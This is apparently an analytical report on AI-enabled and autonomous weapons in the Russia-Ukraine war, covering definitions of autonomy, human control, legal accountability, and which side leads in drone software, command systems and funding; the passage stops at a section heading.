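A strike has four steps: finding a possible target, choosing it over other objects nearby, approving the attack and steering the weapon to impact. Software can do any of these while people do the rest.

| System | Find | Choose | Approve | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| FPV drone with last-mile guidance | Person, sometimes with recognition software | Person | Person | Software |
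| Avengers and Delta, with an ordinary FPV drone | Software and analysts | People | Commander | Person |
| Drone that searches an area alone | Software | Software | Person, before launch, for an area and a type of target | Software |

The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. Only the drone that searches alone meets this definition. A drone with last-mile guidance doesn't, because it engages a target it didn't select. Delta doesn't either, because it helps people select targets but can't engage them.

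A weapon is autonomous if it selects its target without a person, however simple its technology. A crude drone that dives at the first warm object it detects therefore counts, while a more sophisticated one that crosses 500 kilometres of Russia without satellite navigation does not if a pilot then picks the target.

Bondar and Mande use a much stricter standard in *Defining Autonomy*. Given a goal, a drone must plan its own route, find and identify the target, and work out how to strike it. They say nobody has fielded true autonomy by that standard, although Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the paper, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The two statements are compatible only if "autonomous" means something weaker in the second.

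Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the TFL-1 guidance module, told Kakissis that image recognition can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly to it autonomously. In the company's own drone, a person chooses the target. That seems to be as much the company's choice as a technical limit, so a policy change could remove the person sooner than an engineering breakthrough would.

### Ukraine still has no definition

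In March 2025, CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned. Little seems to have changed since then. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reported that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, but that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception.

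A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to apply without a definition of them. Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a truck, the radio link fails, and the truck disappears behind trees. A truck comes out the other side and the drone hits it. If it was a different truck, the software has in effect selected a target that nobody approved. Older software that followed a patch of pixels would probably have lost the first truck and missed, so better tracking makes this case more likely.

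A new law may not help much. In June 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation convened a working group to draft an AI law in line with European Union rules, according to ZN.UA's *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword*. But the EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so a law that copied it faithfully would not cover weapons. The column argues that Ukraine should regulate how people use the technology rather than the technology itself, because the same recognition software can steer an interceptor towards a Shahed or a strike drone towards a convoy. This distinction is sensible because nobody is aboard a Shahed, so an interceptor that picks its own target in the air puts far fewer people at risk than a strike drone that does so on a road.

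### Assaults without infantry

In December 2024, Ukraine carried out its first fully unmanned assault near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns while the drones attacked from above. The surviving robots then drove back behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS reports that the attack destroyed the Russian positions and that people steered the robots remotely throughout.

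In 2026 Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, or about 240 a day. Assaults were probably a small share of these missions, since Ukraine also uses robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines. The Decoder warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", but its evidence is the earlier Lyptsi assault, and it doesn't describe who or what steered the machines in 2026.

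Remote control saves lives but not much labour. If each ground robot needs its own operator, an assault with 50 robots takes 50 operators, plus the people who load and repair the machines. Robots that drove themselves would need fewer operators, but CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous navigation on the ground. Driving is harder to automate than flying because a robot has to get past craters, mud and wire.

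The Russian soldiers in the 2026 capture surrendered, and the laws of war forbid attacks on people who have clearly done so. A remote operator watching through a camera could recognise the surrender and hold fire, which a simple autonomous weapon cannot do.

### Systems that may have chosen for themselves

The GOGOL-M, the "mothership" that Ukraine tested in combat in May 2025, is a more serious candidate for autonomy. Its maker claimed that it could carry out missions autonomously. That could mean flying to the stored coordinates of a parked bomber that a person had already chosen, or searching a road and attacking any truck it found. Only the second would pass the American test, and the claim is too general to show which the maker meant.

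*The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, a June 2026 opinion column in The Straits Times, claims that Hornet drones struck targets around Mariupol "all without human intervention". This is probably wrong, or at least overstated, because a person can control the Hornet over Starlink, and even worried Russian bloggers did not expect full automation until months later.

The clearest Ukrainian case is a test near Bakhmut in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled quadcopters flew to a selected area with no radio link and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. He said operators then sent other drones to inspect the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his statements are the only evidence that soldiers have died this way.

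If the account is accurate, the drones easily meet the American definition. Their reported result, three targets hit with ten drones, is only about what skilled pilots achieve with ordinary FPV drones, according to CSIS, although the area may have held no other targets. Ukraine did not scale the technology up, according to dev.ua. A single unpublicised trial is consistent with CSIS's finding in March 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, if CSIS meant regular use.

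### What a human in the loop can do

Ukrainian forces told CSIS that they keep a human in the loop, meaning a person decides whether to attack and can override the software. In the long run, they want to automate everything except that decision. Bondar and Mande expect people to eventually move "onto the loop", where they supervise the weapons and step in only when something goes wrong.

Overriding a drone requires a radio link, so in the earlier example of the tank with its own jammer, nobody could call off the attack in the last 11 seconds. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and it can spend a minute in the air. The drone's operator had at least seen the particular target, which doesn't happen when a drone searches an area alone.

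Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop framework is "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority, and that it changes nothing if a pilot disagrees with the software and turns out to be right. The second claim is hard to accept, because a pilot who rightly refuses to attack a civilian car saves the people in it. The worry about pressure is reasonable, particularly for staff who check hundreds of suggestions a day, but it applies less to an FPV pilot, who has usually found the target personally. Tsvok's planned operating system would recommend decisions to commanders, which would bring the same pressure into headquarters.

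Fedorov's forecast of cheap drones that find and destroy targets reflects his expectation that Russia will learn to counter Ukraine's mid-range strikes. He told the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN in June 2026 that Russia had no answer to them yet, but that once it found one, Ukraine would need something new, such as drone autonomy. Near the front, a person can usually still choose the target, because the pilot sees it before losing the link. A hundred kilometres behind the front, if Russia learned to block the satellite connection, Ukraine could attack moving trucks only with autonomous drones.

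Zelenskyy describes the same prospect as a danger. In September 2025 he told the United Nations that it was "only a matter of time" before drones targeted people by themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race and AI war* (2025). On 23 September 2026 he told the General Assembly that there was a real likelihood of AI, and not only people, deciding what happens on the battlefield as early as 2027, ZN.UA reported. He called for the world to slow the development of lethal weapons and for peace before then.

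His warning and Fedorov's plan conflict less than they seem to. A government can want an agreement that restrains both armies and still build the weapon as long as the other army is building it, but the difficulty is that Russia can reason the same way.

### Does a country under attack have to justify it?

Hoskins has doubts about human control, but he thinks a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. Azhnyuk told Kakissis that people have worried about destructive tools since the invention of fire, and that a person ultimately decides how to use them. He sells the drones, but his comparison of them to "calculators" is fair for a module that only follows a target a pilot has locked.

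Ukraine has a strong case for using effective weapons because it was invaded, but the laws of war bind attacker and defender equally. Those laws do not ban every weapon that selects its own targets, so Ukraine has to justify how and where it uses such a weapon. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told UNITED24 Media that there is clearly a need for clarity.

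The survival argument is weak on testing. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can evaluate it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. The Bakhmut trial fits that description, because the evaluation included inspecting the bodies afterwards. An army fighting for survival can't spend years on trials, but it can compare a model's choices with those of experienced pilots on recorded video before letting the model attack anyone.

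### Telling soldiers from civilians

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and their property. Even if targeting software has the same error rates everywhere, the share of its targets that are civilian depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose it flags 95% of military trucks as targets, but also 5% of civilian ones. On a track near the front, where 900 of 1,000 trucks are military, it would flag 855 military trucks and five civilian ones. On a highway far behind the front, where 50 of 1,000 are military, it would flag about 48 of each. If every flagged truck were attacked, half of the attacks on the highway would be on civilian trucks.

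Autonomous drones would therefore be much harder to use on the roads to Crimea than in a field near Bakhmut. Ukraine might reduce the danger by limiting attacks to certain hours or to vehicles such as tanks, but a military supply truck often looks like a civilian one.

Soldiers sometimes disguise themselves, which makes targets harder to identify. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, a Ukrainian drone pilot says Russian troops attacked in Ukrainian uniforms, and the article also describes operations in civilian clothes and vehicles. Software trained to recognize soldiers by their appearance will miss them. If developers retrain it to attack civilian cars near the front, it will also attack families trying to leave.

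Human pilots make these mistakes too, and a tired one may do worse than a good model. A fair comparison would count wrongful attacks by each under similar conditions, but neither army seems to publish such figures. But a pilot can watch a suspicious car for a few minutes or ask a neighbouring unit about it.

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer errors. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argues that no autonomous system should select and attack a human being without meaningful human control. It calls for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest. Such a treaty would allow many interceptors but ban weapons like the Bakhmut drones.

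### Who answers for a wrongful death?

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia as they ran for shelter. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. The drone's operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near the three civilians. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that forensic analysis showed the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

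They were killed by an error in the drone's flight, not in its choice of target. If a person had approved the tanks as a target seconds earlier, they might still have died, though a pilot with a working link might have steered clear of the building. People had already made the dangerous choice to send an unsupervised drone to a petrol station in a city.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current law handles such cases badly. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, but the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The law also requires attackers to verify targets, which nobody can do once a drone is flying autonomously. The usual reply is that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for the consequences and for taking precautions beforehand. In Ukraine's case, according to Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026),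 operators can be criminally responsible for unlawful attacks, and commanders for ordering them or for failing to act when they should have known about them. The Ukrainian state is responsible for violations by its armed forces.

The reply is convincing when the danger was obvious at launch. If a drone attacks any truck it detects, a commander who sends it to a busy civilian road has made an indiscriminate attack, whichever truck it hits. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. The reply is weaker when a commander took reasonable care and the software did something nobody could have foreseen. The rule that holds commanders responsible for what they should have known applies to crimes by subordinates, and a program isn't a subordinate. The state might still owe compensation, but probably nobody would go to prison. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers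 this a gap in the law, but a defender of the present rules could call the incident an accident, like one caused by a faulty fin on a missile.

He overstates his case when he writes that on jammed missions it becomes impossible to verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. Operators inspected the results near Bakhmut, and investigators in Zaporizhzhia worked out what the drone was targeting. A recorder that survived the explosion would help more, but a cheap drone is unlikely to carry one.

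Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a binding treaty with obligations for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. In early September, 128 states agreed on a document on autonomous weapons in Geneva, according to ZN.UA, and governments were due to meet there again in mid-November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. He complains that the experts' report prepared for that meeting assigns no responsibility to technology companies.

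### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Bondar and Mande want the American directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without a person, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". They argue that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and missiles, while the decision to kill is moving into the software that directs them.

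The proposal would close a loophole. For example, a program could spot a truck on video, pick it as a target and send its coordinates to a simple drone, which would fly there and explode without anyone approving the strike. An official who examined the program and the drone separately might classify neither as an autonomous weapon, because the program carries no explosive and the drone doesn't select the target.

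Their explanation is much broader than their definition. They write that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that includes Griselda, because a transcript of an intercepted call can lead to a strike even if people make every later decision. Rules that treated transcription software like a self-targeting drone would waste reviewers' time on the wrong systems. The definition itself is better, because it would exclude Delta as long as a commander approves each strike but cover it if Ukraine let the software assign targets and launch drones by itself.

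The proposal was well timed, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. The directive was last updated in 2023, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it lacks specific testing protocols for the new technology. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers a more modest update of the existing definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or changed the definition. A new directive would not bind Ukraine, but American companies that supply both armies, as the Hornet's maker may hope to, would have good reason to design their products to fit it.

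## Has software given Ukraine a lead over Russia?

Ukraine has better command software than Russia and probably better training data, but by late 2026 Russia seemed to be ahead in drones that find their own targets. Kiro's column doesn't compare the two countries' software. It comes closest when it claims that Ukraine has cut its adaptation cycle, the time it needs to respond to a change by the enemy, from years to several weeks, but that gives Ukraine an edge only if Russia takes longer.

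Much of the praise for Ukraine's speed compares it with Western armies rather than Russia's, but Ukraine could be years ahead of NATO and still be level with Russia. In September 2026, for example, Gillian Tett urged the West to catch up with Ukraine on AI in combat in a Financial Times column, which 2plus2.ua summarised in *Україна вже тестує війну майбутнього* (2026).

### What takes weeks and what takes years

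If a drone crew finds that its guidance software keeps losing track of vehicles against fresh snow, the crew can send the developers video of the failed attacks. The developers label the frames, retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at other tasks. A few crews then try the new version, and if it works, the developers send it to every unit with the same module. Most of these steps take days, so the whole process could plausibly take several weeks.

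Supplying a new component takes longer than updating software. In September, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video* that the switch would make Ukraine's analogue detectors ineffective once complete. A software update can't help a receiver that can't pick up the new signal, so Ukraine may have to buy new detectors and deliver them to units along the whole front.

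The Ukrainian example of fast development with the clearest dates also involves hardware. *Ukraine's soldiers cracked problem US chased for 30 years* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a drone that carries the Desantnyk combat robot and drops it behind Russian lines. Soldiers took it from idea to combat in 10 days, faster than Kiro claims, but equipping an army takes much more than a first use in combat. Nobody seems to have published an equally well-dated case of a complaint that led to a software update, which leaves a gap in the evidence for a thesis about algorithms.

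Mass production and official adoption still take much longer than weeks. Russia's Molniya first appeared in combat in May 2024, and 16 months later reports put launches of its second version at about 2,200 a month. Delta began as a volunteers' map and took nine years to reach every level of command. Kiro's "years" probably refers to buying a new weapon, and "several weeks" to modifying one that soldiers already have. If so, the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

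Faster programming helps most when the improvement runs on equipment already at the front. Suppose a new module needs three weeks of software work and 15 weeks of manufacturing and delivery. Cutting the software work to one week reduces the total wait by 11%, from 18 weeks to 16. If the same improvement can run on modules that units already have, the wait falls from three weeks to one.

Ukraine's lead also depends on how fast Russia responds. Suppose each army introduces a useful change every 12 weeks, Russia needs six weeks to answer a Ukrainian change, and Ukraine needs three to answer a Russian one. Ukraine then has an unanswered advantage half the time and Russia a quarter of the time. If Russia also cuts its response time to three weeks, each has an unanswered advantage a quarter of the time, and Ukraine loses its lead even though it is no slower than before.

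Ukraine's military doesn't sound confident that it is innovating fast enough. In September 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reported the military's warning that the following year would demand faster innovation, including in AI and autonomous systems.

### Can Russia copy the software?

A software lead might last longer than a hardware lead if software is harder to copy. CSIS reported in March 2025 that drone designs are copied within weeks, whereas encrypted software is hard to analyze. An engineer who recovers a crashed drone can measure the frame, identify the parts and order the same ones, but can't read its trained model without the encryption key.

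Encryption protects software only if developers use it. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) reports that the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried an unencrypted computer, and Ukrainian investigators could read its object-recognition code. An unprotected model is easier to copy than a drone because copying a file doesn't require a factory.

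Ukraine has little use for a model trained to find Ukrainian targets, but it could run the model on pictures of decoys and camouflage to learn what fools it. People were already discussing dummy targets as a defence by October, when Maksym Savanevskyi wrote about them for LB.ua. Russia could run the same tests on any Ukrainian model it managed to read.

Both sides can build on freely available technology. The V2U, Russia's most autonomous drone, reportedly runs a version of YOLO, the free software that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law also started from. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that, for command and office work, Russian developers adapt foreign models that anyone can download, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen. The main things each army can keep to itself are its labelled footage and the models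 it trains on that footage.

Encryption doesn't protect ideas. A soldier who jams a drone and sees it keep following a truck learns that last-mile guidance works, and engineers on the soldier's side can then write their own version. Writing the software may take much longer than copying a drone's frame, so software can still give one side a head start, but only of months or perhaps a few years, and only while that side keeps improving.

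### What does the V2U do by itself?

The V2U is probably the new drone that Russia was testing in small groups in mid-2025. In an April 2026 CSIS study of Russian drones, Kateryna Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The best evidence is that V2Us Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no means of communication. Those recovered in June and July had modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have stayed in contact. Russia made this change in three to five months, which also suggests that it is not slow to adapt.

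Without a link, nobody can steer the drone or approve its target after launch. It is reasonable to conclude that the drone chooses its own targets, although the lack of a link alone doesn't prove it. A drone could also fly to coordinates stored beforehand, but Russia would hardly need to install a fairly powerful computer and recognition software for that.

Sources disagree about how much further the V2U's abilities go. It still falls short of true autonomy by the stricter standard that Bondar and Mande used two months later. CSIS says it picks out objects by contrast, shape and motion without identifying what they are, but Serhii Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, says Russia has trained its networks to recognise tanks, cars, railways and locomotives. The difference matters for civilians, because a drone that attacks anything with the right contrast, shape and motion can't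 try to tell a tank from a bus.

The evidence for swarming, in which drones coordinate, is weaker. CSIS describes groups of six or seven V2Us that fly in formation and may recognise one another by markings on their wings, but it says it has inferred this and cannot confirm it. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* expands this to coordination "across dozens of drones" and offers no evidence beyond the CSIS study.

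CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision the drones made together. But V2Us still carried modems that summer, so a person may have redirected them.

### Russia's advantage in numbers

Beskrestnov thinks Russia has overtaken Ukraine in the mass use of neural networks on board drones. He told the Ukrainian site DOU in September 2026 that Russia has a mass-produced system that has long been in wide use along the whole front, according to Korrespondent.net's *ШІ на борту дронів* (2026). He said Ukraine has similar applications and prototypes but cannot yet produce them in comparable numbers.

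This is strong evidence because a Ukrainian presidential adviser has no obvious reason to flatter Russia, although he may have wanted to alarm his own government into spending more. It conflicts with Yehor Firsov's statement in November that Ukraine was a step ahead.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating basic homing and more advanced guidance as the same function. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic homing, a simple form of last-mile guidance. It follows a contrasting, moving object without identifying it, so it may well lose targets that The Fourth Law's newer software would keep. But Russia installs it by default on a drone that originally cost about $300, whereas many Ukrainian units have to obtain guided drones or modules separately.

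Launch counts don't show a large Russian lead in this simpler kind of guidance. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026, or over 3,300 a month. The months are almost a year apart, the drones do different jobs, and nobody has counted Ukraine's many other guided drones, so the figures show at most that both armies use AI drones by the thousand.

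Searching for targets without an operator is much rarer. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia case was a Molniya with this ability, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes its AI system as experimental. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), investigators who examined the wreckage of that drone and of drones from several other attacks believe Russia lets AI choose the final target. Beskrestnov's "serial" is easier to reconcile with "experimental" if he means the V2U and the Molniya's ordinary homing, and the self-searching Molniya is newer. Ukraine's only well-described equivalent is still the Bakhmut trial of 2024. Russia therefore seems to be ahead here, though more in its willingness to use such weapons than in software that Ukraine couldn't write.

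### AI in the raids on cities

Russia is also adding AI to the long-range drones it launches at Ukrainian cities. Frontliner dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. It also says the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, finds and strikes targets by itself. Yet in September 2026 Beskrestnov said it was a matter of time before Shaheds used neural networks to recognise targets. Frontliner may be relying on a few test drones or on Russia's description.

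The evidence on navigation is stronger. The first reported use of a Geran-5 version that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images was on 27 September 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Reportedly Starts Using New Geran-5 Drone With Cruise Missile-Style Navigation*. American cruise missiles have used this method since the 1980s, but it makes satellite jamming much less useful. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that have an autonomous guidance system, though "guidance" could mean navigation, recognition or both.

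There is less evidence that AI plans these raids. Frontliner claims that Russian drones adjust their tasks during an attack to suit the weather and Ukrainian air defences, but doesn't explain how it knows. Human planners with good maps and reports from earlier raids could achieve much the same result. According to CSIS, Russian doctrine calls for AI to forecast events, generate scenarios and recommend options, while commanders make the decisions.

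Kryzhanivska relays the idea that Russia has been sending dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems. This is plausible because cameras record far more detail by day, but daytime raids also exhaust air defence crews and disrupt work in cities.

### Delta's Russian rivals

Ukraine's clearest software lead is in command systems. In August 2025, the month Ukraine introduced Delta across its army, Russia's defence minister announced Svod, a system meant to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield. CSIS reports that developers had worked on Svod since 2024 and planned its first field trials for autumn 2025. Russia was still preparing to deploy it in January 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”*.

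Russia had tried this before with an earlier tactical system, which it used in a 2016 exercise and was producing by 2018, but units reported unreliable data links, poor integration and little resistance to jamming. CSIS blames organisation more than technology. Soviet-era institutes that are good at building missiles ran the software projects, and they still collected users' requirements largely on paper questionnaires. Svod is also supposed to make up for rigid command and slow decisions, which software can't easily do. A better map can show a unit its target sooner, but the unit still loses time if it must wait for a senior officer's permission to fire.

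Russian drone crews are better equipped than this history suggests, because they also have Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs built by civilian developers. The programs turn drone footage into targeting data for artillery and other units, and CSIS says they have cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. The two armies' software may therefore be fairly close at linking a single drone crew to a nearby gun, but Ukraine has the advantage in connecting the whole army.

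The Russian theorists who name Delta as a Ukrainian advantage are better witnesses on whether Ukraine leads Russia than the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll. He called Delta "absolutely incredible" at a Senate hearing in May 2026, according to Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони* (2026), but he was comparing it with American systems. C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, warned in March 2026 of Russian advantages "accelerated by digitalization and AI", but it cites Bondar's work, so its warning isn't independent evidence that Russia has caught up.

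Ukraine also seems to lead in AI for language. Russia's military rates its own AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, where 9 means proven in use, but its AI for text at only 1 to 3. Ukraine already has a system, Griselda, for soldiers' chats and intercepted calls. The Russian ratings are self-assessments, but an army has little reason to understate its own progress. This gap could close sooner than most, because text models have improved quickly and are easy to download.

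Russia has also started to catch up in data. In 2025 its military began systematically collecting drone video, telemetry, strike results and records of each pilot's performance. If footage loses value as fast as in the earlier example, a newcomer collecting at Ukraine's rate would have 94% as much useful footage as Ukraine after two years. It is unknown whether Russia labels its video as well as Ukraine does.

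### State money and garage workshops

Russia is far behind the United States and China in the most capable AI models. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) blames Russia's foreign policy, because the seizure of Crimea isolated its researchers and the full-scale invasion drove technical talent abroad. Dubow argues that Russia made up for this by investing in narrow military uses of AI.

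The state's targets suit that approach. CSIS reports that Russia wants to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop is roughly the capacity of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips at the precision commonly used for AI, which is tiny by American standards but plenty for training small recognition models. Under the published plans, companies would also invest about $11 billion a year in AI by then, up from $1.5 billion, but this covers the whole economy. Russia's ten-year armament programme is secret, so outsiders cannot say how much the country spends on military AI.

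President Vladimir Putin has also centralised control. In November 2025 he called for a national headquarters to direct the use of AI, and in February 2026 he created a presidential commission whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service. A draft AI law published in March exempts defence.

Russia's central direction of drone development has had mixed results. The manufacturer Kronshtadt, which depended on state contracts, had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that any reached the front, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Volunteers developed the Molniya drone in garages, and the state financed mass production only after it had proved itself in combat. If the new commission helps Russia mass-produce combat-proven designs more often, it could give Russia a serious advantage over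 Ukraine, which has to support about 400 types of drone, but if it picks the designs itself, it may repeat the failure at Kronshtadt.

Russia's software also relies on its enemies' hardware. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies accounted for 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia product that is not sold in Russia but is available through resellers. Sanctions have not stopped the supply, but they probably make it more expensive and less certain, a problem Ukraine doesn't have.

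### Who was ahead, and when

| Function | Which side seemed to be ahead | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance to a target that a person chose | Neither clearly; Russia installs it more uniformly, while some Ukrainian software is more advanced | September 2025 to October 2026 |
| Drones that search for targets alone | Russia | September 2026 |
| Command software | Ukraine | June 2026 |
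| Training data | Ukraine, probably by a shrinking margin | August 2026 |
| Number of strike drones | Ukraine, by 1.3 to 1 according to a Ukrainian official | April 2026 |
| Speed of change | Neither clearly | September 2026 |

These leads don't closely match the changes in fortune at the front. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that Russian drones were probably achieving some of the effects of battlefield air interdiction, attacks on supplies and reinforcements before they reach the fighting. Ukraine was losing its supply routes even though it had the better command software. It had just extended Delta to its whole army, while Russia had only announced an equivalent.

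Tactics and training explain much of Russia's success that year. Its elite drone organisation, Rubikon, hunted vehicles, antennas and satellite terminals behind Ukrainian lines. Rubikon's members also set up schools near the front and taught other troops, and Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian methods. CSIS concludes that training, "not hardware alone", determines results on the battlefield. This is also an objection to Kiro, because a crew that knows where to wait achieves more with the same drone and software.

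By the summer of 2026 Ukraine was the one restricting traffic far behind the front, with a mid-range campaign that relied more on cheap drones and satellite links than on AI. Russia had moved ahead in drones that find their own targets, but Ukraine still gained the advantage on the supply roads.

As of December 2026, Russia has more experience than Ukraine with drones that search alone. That lead could become more important if Russia learned to block those satellite links, because the more experienced side would then have the advantage.

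## Is Ukraine a world centre of military AI, and would its lead outlast the war?

Kiro argues that Ukraine is becoming one of the world's key centres of military AI and that it will have a global advantage in combat-tested AI and defence technology after the war. Ukraine is already the best place outside Russia to find out whether military AI works in combat, but it is much weaker in investment, original research and exports. Its greatest strength, combat testing, also depends on the war continuing, while Kiro's forecast assumes the war has ended.

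### Many companies, little capital

*Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reported that more than 200 companies in Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, were working on AI in 2025. Late that year, *Brave1 launches new grant programme for Ukrainian component manufacturers* put the whole cluster at 2,300 manufacturers with more than 4,800 products, so roughly one company in eleven worked on AI. Kiro's figure of "hundreds" of projects is about right for AI but far too low for the cluster. Some of the 200 companies may have only a prototype, so the ministry's count of more than 70 AI products in service in August 2026 is a better guide to what has reached soldiers.

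Estimates of how much money Ukrainian defence start-ups raise differ, mainly because some include government grants. Resilience Media counts only venture capital rounds whose size was made public. UNITED24 Media's *Why Global Investors Are Pouring Millions Into Ukraine's Combat-Tested Defense Tech* gives Brave1's own series, and *Ukraine's Defense Tech Boom*, also from UNITED24 Media, gives a separate total. Both the series and the total include grants.

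| What the estimate covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed venture rounds (Resilience Media) | $0.2m | $37.9m | $57.2m |
| Investment and grants (Brave1) | $5m | $59m | $105m |
| Known investment and Brave1 grants (UNITED24 Media) | under $10m, without grants | over $55m | $129m |

The government says the $105 million was about a third of Europe's early-stage investment in defence technology, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian defense startups raised over $105 million in 2025* (2025). It puts the European total at about $200 million. The share is a third only if that total excludes Ukraine (105 ÷ 305 is 34%). The comparison also includes grants in the Ukrainian figure but only investment rounds in the European one. Counting only Ukraine's $57.2 million of disclosed venture rounds reduces its share to 22%.

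Ukraine falls far behind once companies need money to grow. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026) reports that start-ups in Munich alone raised $1.7 billion for defence, security and resilience in 2025, about 30 times Ukraine's disclosed venture capital. Helsing, which develops military AI, raised 43% of Munich's total. Start-ups in London and Cambridge together raised $2.4 billion. The fund's category is broader than defence, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

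The funding gap remained in 2026. Tech.eu's *Ukraine startup funding in 2026* (2026) counts €220 million for Ukrainian start-ups in all sectors by 6 November, €156 million of it in January alone. That is 0.3% of the European total. Every count misses some deals, because a significant share of investment happens in secret, according to one of UNITED24 Media's sources. But secret deals would have to total many times the public ones for Ukraine to match Germany or Britain.

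There is little sign that Ukraine is a centre of original AI research either. Breaking Defense described Ukrainian developers as starting from publicly available models and training them on battlefield data. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) found that AI was still being deployed experimentally and overwhelmingly in supporting roles. Ukrainian engineers are good at making existing methods work on a cheap chip, under jamming, for a soldier who has had a day's training. This skill is valuable and hard to learn elsewhere, but competitors can copy it more easily than they could copy a new kind of AI. Ukrainian products can also compete abroad. InternetUA reported in November that one with an AI guidance module came third in a NATO contest called Persistent Airfield Denial.

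No other NATO partner can match Ukraine in combat testing, and the alliance has begun to pay for access to that testing. NATO (2025) announced €10 million in grants, half of it from Ukraine, for teams of Ukrainian and allied companies working on air defence, counter-drone systems and communications. The teams must test their products through Brave1's Test in Ukraine platform, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026). NATO had planned to collect bids in February 2026, but the deadline for first expressions of interest was 3 August, six months in which drone designs at the front may have changed four times.

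### How Brave1 works

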